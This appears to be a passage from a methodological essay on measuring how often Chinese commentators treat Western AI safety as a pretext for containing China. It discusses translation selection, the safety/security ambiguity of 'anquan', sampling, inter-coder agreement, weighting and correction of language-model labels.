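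Headlines then strayed further from the texts. Castillo and Chan's report has a section headed "Beijing accuses US of trying to hold it back", but the accusations in it come from a Global Times editorial and from the Commerce Ministry's remarks on distillation. In their main headline, Beijing is answering a call to "curb China's AI development". About two and a half hours later, the Pakistani newspaper The News International covered the same Foreign Ministry reply in *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Its first paragraph describes the ministry as objecting to restrictions on chip sales. Guo Jiakun's remarks don't make clear whether he meant the curbs or the safety warning, but the first headline presents them as a reply to the curbs and the second as a reply to the warning.

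Xiao Qian appears in both kinds of source, and her tone changed with the occasion. MIRI's last entry quotes her on "the existential risks of AI" in April 2025, and Stan reports her later remark about Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Apart from Stan's error about the Commerce Ministry, the individual items in most of these reports are accurate, as are those in MIRI's memo. But none of the statements MIRI quotes describes Western AI safety as a means of containment, while the only Chinese opinion in the Reuters report is that safety is a pretext. A reader who treated either source as a sample would put the share of Chinese commentators who hold the view at 0% based on the memo, or 100% based on the Reuters report. Some of the contrast comes from timing, since MIRI's July edition preceded Amodei's essay. But an October edition would still have left out the Global Times commentary if it had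 kept the same title.

### What translators look for

Specialist translation projects cover far more Chinese material than news agencies, and several of them explain how they choose it. The most personal rule is that of Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who writes the newsletter ChinAI. He said on a McKinsey podcast that he usually translated a piece he "really enjoyed reading that week". He gives a whole issue to texts he considers particularly important, as he explains in *The Bostrom of China?*, which presents an essay on the risks of superintelligence by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at CASS.

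That rule favours original and well-argued writing over routine accusations of American hegemony, so ChinAI may understate how common such accusations are. Ding, an American professor, also writes some of the newsletter himself. His *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from May 2026, attacks seven of Anthropic's assumptions and warns that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation on safety. An automated search of the archive for Chinese criticism of Anthropic would wrongly include this piece.

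Concordia AI's newsletter has a narrower subject and, according to its first issue, concentrates on China's role in reducing AI risks, "particularly extreme risks from frontier AI models". In September 2026, its titles and subtitles were much calmer than the news agencies' reports, which were quoting Global Times. They referred to a regulator's warning about loss of control, a new version of the state's AI safety framework, the American employees' statement on pacing and the talks between the two governments.

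*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* has a similar slant but clearly states how it chose its subjects. It covers Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo because they were among the scientists most vocal on safety and had received less Western coverage than some others. These criteria make it clear that the three are not a representative sample of Chinese scientists.

Other projects select for official weight. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, runs an archive called Interpret: China. CSIS lists five criteria for choosing documents:

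- the affiliations and reputations of the author and publisher
- how widely others cite the document
- whether it helps to show the range of debate
- whether it gives the official line or a new argument that might affect policy
- whether its author meant it as a signal to audiences at home or abroad

Opposing views can meet these criteria. A ministry's complaint about containment qualifies as the official line, and a scholar's unusual essay rejecting that complaint qualifies as a new argument. But an ordinary engineer with a common opinion doesn't meet any of them.

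CSET at Georgetown University leans even more towards official documents. *Tech-Related Chinese National Strategies* (2022) collects the translations of technology strategies that CSET considered "most noteworthy", beginning with the 14th Five-Year Plan. CSET has also translated an export control bill, notices about recruiting foreign experts and a state think tank's article on civil-military integration. Documents like these seldom discuss why Americans worry about AI, so if none of them described AI safety as a means of containment, that would be very weak evidence that the view is rare.

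The choice of texts at Geopolitechs and the China Media Project depends more on their editors' contacts and interests. The engineer's reply to Amodei reached English readers through Geopolitechs because its editor was in the right WeChat groups. The China Media Project studies political language, so its researchers have a reason to pick texts for their slogans and unusual wording rather than for how widely their opinions are shared.

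Tanner Greer, director of the Center for Strategic Translation, comes closest to claiming that the translated texts are representative. In the City Journal interview *Parsing China*, he calls the selection process "fairly informal". His staff start with a topic, read dozens of essays by academics and public intellectuals, and commission translations of the five to eight that they think best represent the whole. If dozens of writers return to the same themes, he takes that as a consensus. This is a sensible way to learn what a debate is about, but readers see only the five to eight translated essays, with no count of how many of the others agreed.

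There is some evidence that the choice of texts matters more than errors in translating them. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation*, a 2026 article in the journal Babel, compared 335 Chinese texts from Interpret: China with their English versions. The study found that the archive's ideological slant came more from how texts were selected and presented than from systematic differences between the two versions. The archive repeatedly portrayed China in terms of geopolitical competition and economic development. The translations often preserved the originals' grievance and urgency, but the archive's framing could redirect them. Because CSIS chose all 335 texts, the study can't show how much more aggrieved they are than the Chinese writing CSIS passed over.

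Translators can reasonably reply that they never set out to collect a representative sample. Most of what Chinese outlets publish about AI on a given day is product news and reposts, so a random selection would be representative but nearly useless. Someone trying to predict Chinese policy will learn more from one Qiushi essay than from a hundred ordinary blog posts. Readers are the ones making a mistake if they treat an archive of influential or novel texts as an opinion poll.

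### Official English versions

The Chinese government also translates many of its own statements, and the translations can differ from the Chinese. In *What's Lost in Translation?*, Mokry summarises a study she published in the journal Foreign Policy Analysis in 2022. She took 91 official texts from 2013 to 2019, some of them speeches and others policy papers, and picked out the passages on how Beijing sees the world, what it wants abroad and how it plans to get it. She then compared the Chinese wording of these passages with the official English translations. She classed a difference as minor if it left the meaning intact, as one of degree if it made the statement stronger or weaker, and as substantive if it changed the meaning significantly.

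More than half of the documents differed in some way between Chinese and English, and almost half had at least one difference of substance or degree. According to Mokry, 91% of the differences of substance and 68% of those of degree changed the intentions China signalled. In 70% of the substantive cases, the Chinese version signalled more ambitions that conflict with existing international norms. For example, the Chinese version of the report to the party's 19th congress says the government intends to accelerate the transformation of global governance, while the English version says it has encouraged the evolution of global governance.

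A researcher who coded only official English texts would therefore probably record too little hostility, as happened with the shortened English version of the Commerce Ministry's statement on distillation. Mokry's percentages don't measure the size of this error, because a long document counts as different even if a single passage changed, and she studied general foreign policy texts from before the current argument about AI. The gaps also varied by type of document, appearing in every party congress report but not in most domestic speeches by the party leader and foreign ministers. MultiLingual's *Beijing English Translations Spark Diplomatic Debate* adds that Mokry thinks core policy objectives remained intact.

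Some gaps are unintentional. *'Translators and traitors'*, an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, found that the Foreign Ministry's translations vary in quality and are often based on edited paraphrases of what a leader or spokesperson said. Outsiders can also make Chinese statements sound more hostile than they are. Pearls and Irritations' *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation* describes a study that disputed belligerent readings of a speech by Xi. According to the study, Xi was referring to ideological and systemic tensions with the West, not armed conflict.

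Readers who don't know Chinese can catch many of the official changes with machine translation. When Mokry ran the Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL, both tools revealed all the differences in degree that she had found and about 95% or more of the substantive ones. Connotation is harder for these tools than exposing a missing sentence. In *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, Ding relays a translator's example from 2024: Google Translate and ChatGPT both translated "limited evidence" for a claim into Chinese that means evidence does exist, within limits. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but even a perfect translator has to choose an English word for *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

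### One sentence, two codes

Context sometimes makes it clear whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". On 2 August 2026 the commentary account Sanlihe attacked an American ban on new foreign-made robots and power inverters in *给中国AI“扣帽子”，遮不住美国的技术焦虑* (roughly, "Smearing China's AI can't hide America's technology anxiety"). The writer complains of yet another *anquan* "excuse". The American regulator had said that foreigners might use the devices to steal data or shut them down, so the word must mean "security". Because the article has AI in its title, translating the word as "safety" would make a complaint about a trade dispute look like a claim that AI safety is a pretext.

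A July commentary in Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, is harsher. In *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the real supervillain of global AI?"), Hu Dingkun writes that the United States has lately been restricting the foreign release of its advanced models in the name of *anquan*. Hu says the real aim is to preserve America's technological advantage by keeping the best AI from other countries.

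| English rendering | What the reader will understand | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "under the banner of 'safety'" | Warnings about dangerous AI are a cover for holding others back | Pretext claim |
| "under the banner of 'security'" | National security is a cover for export restrictions | Pretext claim about national security, so not a containment reading |

"Security" fits better because Hu Dingkun's examples are the export controls the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models in June and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 only to partners the American government had vetted. But "safety" isn't absurd, since a government might also restrict a model it considers too dangerous for general use.

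Using the same English word for *anquan* throughout the piece doesn't help. Earlier in the piece, Hu Dingkun reports Scott Bessent's remark that the biggest risk in AI is a Chinese lead, rather than *anquan* or unemployment. Science and Technology Daily's English version, *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), sensibly uses "safety" there, since Bessent was comparing China with the risks of the technology itself. A translator who kept "safety" throughout would then produce the pretext claim a few paragraphs later. "Safety" is also the natural choice at the end, where Hu urges China and the United States to manage the *anquan* risks that AI brings.

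Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* uses "safe/secure" when translating a similar line from an essay on national security. The wording is awkward, but it shows coders that the translator had to guess. In Hu Dingkun's sentence about the banner, "security" is the better guess, but a coder can't prove it. The sentence therefore belongs among the doubtful cases, with both possible codes recorded.

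## How prevalence could be measured

To measure how common a claim is, a researcher must not only classify sentences correctly but also know how many texts make the claim and how many could have made it. Three studies of Chinese and Western documents on AI don't supply both numbers, because each counts something else.

### What the document studies count

For *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang measured which words appear near each other in official texts. They collected laws, executive orders and strategies on AI from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025, but don't state how many. Their software split the Chinese into words, using a list of more than 200 policy terms to keep compounds together, and slid a window of 15 words along the text. They then scored pairs of terms with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual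 information:

score = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means neither appears without the other.

The closest neighbour of *anquan* (safety or security) was "stability", with a score of 0.242. Of the 135 windows that contained "stability", 128 (95%) also contained *anquan*, whereas the published counts imply that *anquan* appeared in only about 37% of all windows. The two words are clearly associated, but one use of a word falls into as many as 15 overlapping windows, so the 135 windows could come from as few as nine uses of "stability". This is weak evidence that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous" with maintaining social order, especially as "stability" can also describe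 a service that runs reliably.

Guo and Zhang also measured how central each term was. Degree centrality is the share of the other terms in the network that a term is linked to. *Anquan* had the highest score on the Chinese side, 0.286, or 14 of 49 terms. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with strongly connected terms. On that measure, *anquan* scored only 0.014, far below the term for AI-generated content at 0.484.

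Neither measure can detect the view that Western AI safety is a means of containment, because "contain the safety risks of AI" and "contain China in the name of AI safety" both put "contain", "AI" and "safety" in the same window. The corpus is also made up of official rules and strategies, whose drafters have little reason to discuss Anthropic's motives.

The 2024 compilation by Wasil and Durgin records what people said. Its Chinese part has 12 quotations from seven sources, and seven of the 12 come from two documents, a standard for generative AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged a danger, so their list would leave out the containment view however common it was in China. They left competition between the United States and China for future work. They also call the Chinese scholars who worry about human survival an "influential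 minority", but their method can't show whether that group is a minority.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to a usable method in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They read 44 documents in the original languages, 30 of them Chinese, and coded 430 passages by the risk or governance approach each discussed. They then rated how far the two countries agreed on each subject. Agreement was strong on the need for reliable systems, for example, and weak on privacy.

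But their scheme had no code for motive. If a Chinese document had accused Americans of using safety to hold China back, the coders would have recorded only the risk it mentioned, if any. They excluded think-tank reports, where such accusations are more likely, and 13 of the 30 Chinese documents came from companies. They settled doubtful cases by discussion and didn't calculate how often their coders agreed. These weren't flaws in a study meant to find topics for diplomats to discuss, but they mean that the 241 Chinese passages can't be used to calculate how often Chinese sources describe Western AI safety as containment.

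### Drawing the sample

A sound study would start with a sampling frame for each layer of the debate, a list of the texts or speakers to sample from. Researchers should compile this list before they know which entries are hostile.

| Layer | Sampling frame | Unit | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State media and ministries | Everything on AI from a fixed list of outlets and press briefings | One article or answer | Officials who speak only internally |
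| Specialists | Staff lists of institutes such as CICIR, CASS and Tsinghua's centres, then those people's publications | One person | Analysts who write only for the government |
| Technology press | Everything on AI from a fixed list of sites and WeChat accounts | One article | Small accounts and deleted articles |
| Forums | All threads on chosen events | One post, comment or reply | Deleted posts and silent readers |

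The choice of unit matters most on forums, where a single thread may contain dozens of opinions. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of Chinese online discussions about AI companions, collected 89 posts with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, and coded each of the 3,519 contributions separately while reading it in context. This is a good model for a study of containment readings, but such a study would have to account for people in a thread influencing one another, which makes a hundred replies to one angry post less informative than a hundred replies from separate threads.

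For specialists, by contrast, it makes sense to sample people first and then code several texts by each, because a person's tone can change with the occasion, as Xiao Qian's did. Giving every person the same weight would keep a few analysts who write weekly columns from dominating the result.

The dates should also be random, because the content of Chinese newspapers changes around political events. Stanford SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice* summarizes research by Hannah Waight and colleagues on "scripted propaganda", articles that the state requires newspapers to reprint. These articles rose from about 6% to 8% of the content of party newspapers between 2012 and 2022, but exceeded half on sensitive dates. A sample from the week of a party congress or a summit would therefore largely measure what the leadership wanted in print. Researchers could draw days at random from a whole year and keep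 a separate sample from the days after events such as Amodei's essay.

The same research offers a method for finding reposts. Waight and colleagues looked for near-identical articles that appeared on the same day in at least ten of 46 newspapers, and checked the pattern against leaked propaganda orders. That threshold suits the study of state orders but would miss ordinary copying, such as Beijing Daily's repost of the Global Times commentary. A count of opinions should treat any set of near-identical texts, even a pair, as one opinion and record the number of copies separately as a measure of reach.

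Containment readings may also be rare, in which case a simple random sample would contain too few to study. Researchers at Pinterest had this problem with content that breaks the platform's rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how they sampled suspicious items more heavily and then corrected for the oversampling.

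Researchers could sample texts containing keywords such as *ezhi* (contain) at a higher rate than other texts, then weight the results to correct for the difference. Suppose 10,000 texts discuss an essay, and 1,000 of them contain such a keyword. Coders read 500 of those 1,000 and 450 of the other 9,000. They find containment readings in 200 of the texts with a keyword and nine of those without. Each text they read represents two texts in the first group and 20 in the second, so the estimate is 400 plus 180 out of 10,000, or 5.8%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 209 of 950, or 22%.

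Dobi and colleagues count views rather than items, because one post may reach millions of people and another nobody. Both measures are useful for Chinese texts, since the share of articles shows what writers publish and the share of views what readers see.

### Two coders

The coders should work from the Chinese originals, since official English versions often drop or soften hostile lines. Two people should code each text separately, if possible without seeing the outlet's name, because a coder who knows that a paragraph comes from Global Times will expect hostility.

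Suppose they read 200 texts, and each finds a containment reading in 20 of them. They agree on only ten of those, but they also agree that 170 texts contain none. They therefore agree on 180 of 200 texts, or 90%. Most of that agreement would have happened anyway. Two coders who each picked 20 texts blindly would agree 82% of the time on average, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa removes the part due to chance:

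kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In this case it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A value of 0 would mean that the coders agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 would mean that they always agreed. Researchers often describe values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses these labels, calls them arbitrary.

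Kappa also depends on how common the code is. If each coder had found containment readings in half of the texts, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. A study should therefore publish the full counts along with kappa. In the original example, both coders saw a containment reading in 5% of the texts, and at least one did in 15%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting a single figure reached by discussion, especially when many texts resemble Hu Xijin's column about the cage. If kappa is low, the coders should rewrite their rules and test them on new texts.

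### Intervals and weights

Even perfect coding leaves the luck of the draw. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express it for a percentage. If p is the share in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96, the 95% interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

At most nine of the 61 sources in Duff's study could have openly stated a containment reading. For 9 of 61, the formula gives a range of about 8% to 26%, but the true ceiling for the Chinese technology press could lie outside that range.

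But the formula assumes that the 61 sources were a random sample, whereas Duff collected the sources he could find on four essays. If he found them all, there is no sampling error. If he missed some, they were probably smaller or harder to find than the rest, and the interval doesn't account for that. It also doesn't account for coding mistakes. The formula can help plan a random sample. A margin of error of about five percentage points requires roughly 200 texts per layer if the true rate is near 15%, and nearly 400 if it is near 50%.

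Combining the layers into a figure for "China" adds a problem that a larger sample can't solve. The rates and weights in this table are invented.

| Layer | Rate of containment readings | Weight by audience | Weight by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State media | 80% | 5% | 40% |
| Specialists | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Technology press | 15% | 60% | 15% |
| Forums | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Combined rate | | 30% | 53% |

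The first set of weights might suit someone who wants to know what people interested in AI read, and the second someone who wants to know what officials hear. Using the same evidence, the first person could report that less than a third of Chinese commentary treats AI safety as containment, while the second could report that most of it does. It would be sensible to publish the rate for each layer and to give a combined figure only with its weights and the reason for them.

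### Correcting machine labels

Two people can't read 100,000 texts, so most large studies will use a language model to label them. The model will make mistakes, but researchers can correct for these if they know how frequent they are. Sensitivity is the share of real containment readings that the model catches, and specificity is the share of other texts that it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this correction, which dates from 1978:

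true rate = (labelled rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model labels 20% of texts as claiming that Western AI safety is a means of containment, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or about 14%. In a set of 1,000 texts, about 143 would make the claim. The model would correctly label 114 of them and wrongly label 86 of the other 857, for a total of 200.

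False alarms inflate the estimate most when a view is rare. If only 2% of technology articles contained the claim, the same model would label more than 11% of them. Small errors in the specificity also change the corrected rate considerably. In the example, a specificity of 0.95 instead of 0.90 would give a corrected rate of 20%, and 0.85 would give about 8%.

Researchers therefore need people to check many labels. If the model labels 2,000 texts and people check 100 that really make the containment claim and 100 that don't, the interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend puts prevalence between about 5% and 21%. Checking 500 texts without the claim instead of 100 narrows the range to about 10% to 19%. Most of the checking should go to texts without the claim.

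If a model labels very poorly, checking its labels will not make the estimate reliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1. If they add up to 1.1, a change of one percentage point in the labelled rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

The checks also have to use Chinese texts from each layer. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Labelling articles is a different task from answering questions, and newer models may behave differently, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that error rates measured on English texts apply to Chinese ones. Even among Chinese texts, a model might label technology articles accurately but mistake complaints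 about "overstretching" national security for pretext claims, which would inflate the measured rate for state media in particular.

### Matching the proposals

Even an accurate measure of how common the view is wouldn't show what people are reacting to. Sheehan and Zhuang found a contrast between the official silence in July and the quick replies to Amodei's essay. This suggests that his requests for curbs on China caused the hostility, but one comparison isn't enough to establish that.

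A better test would use a dozen or more pairs of Western safety proposals. One proposal in each pair would include measures against China, such as chip controls, and the other would not. The two should otherwise be as similar as possible, including in the author's fame, the amount of Western news coverage, the measures proposed for AI companies, and how close to a summit or a new round of sanctions they were published. The researchers should choose the pairs before reading any Chinese replies, because otherwise they may pick pairs that confirm what they expect.

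They would also need American statements on AI that contain no safety proposal, because accusations of containment aren't limited to safety proposals, as Qi's article shows. With invented figures, the share of replies accusing Americans of trying to hold China back might look like this:

| American statement | With measures against China | Without such measures |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes safety steps | 45% | 12% |
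| Concerns other AI policy | 42% | 10% |

In this case, the measures add more than 30 percentage points and the safety content only two or three, so Chinese writers would be objecting mainly to the measures. If the figure for safety proposals without measures were 40% instead of 12%, they would be suspicious of safety itself. The study should also record how many outlets in the sampling frame replied, since a percentage is meaningless if there were no replies.

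Researchers could control the differences more tightly by randomly assigning Chinese readers to read the same essay with or without its passages about China, then asking both groups why they think the author wrote it. The cut versions of *The Adolescence of Technology* show that such an essay still reads naturally without some of those passages. The answers would still describe only the people who agreed to take part.

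### Private belief

The text counts in these designs measure what people publish, and Chinese writers have strong reasons to keep some opinions to themselves. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, reports that the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, and suspended her account after she warned that surveillance and a planned national internet identity system would extend state control. Other critics will have noticed, so their silence about such policies is not evidence that they agree.

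What people say publicly may differ from what they believe, which could distort a count of the containment view in either direction. The rate in published texts would be too high if people made a politically safe accusation without much conviction, and too low if officials kept their suspicions quiet before a summit. Better sampling can't separate these cases, because the texts would be the same whether or not the writers meant them.

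Anonymous surveys can help a little. In a list experiment, half of the respondents see four harmless statements about AI, and the other half see the same four plus the claim that Americans use AI safety to hold China back. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% agree with the extra claim, and no one has had to reveal whether they do. This works for engineers or students who are willing to answer a survey, but senior officials, whose private views matter most for policy, are the least likely to take part.
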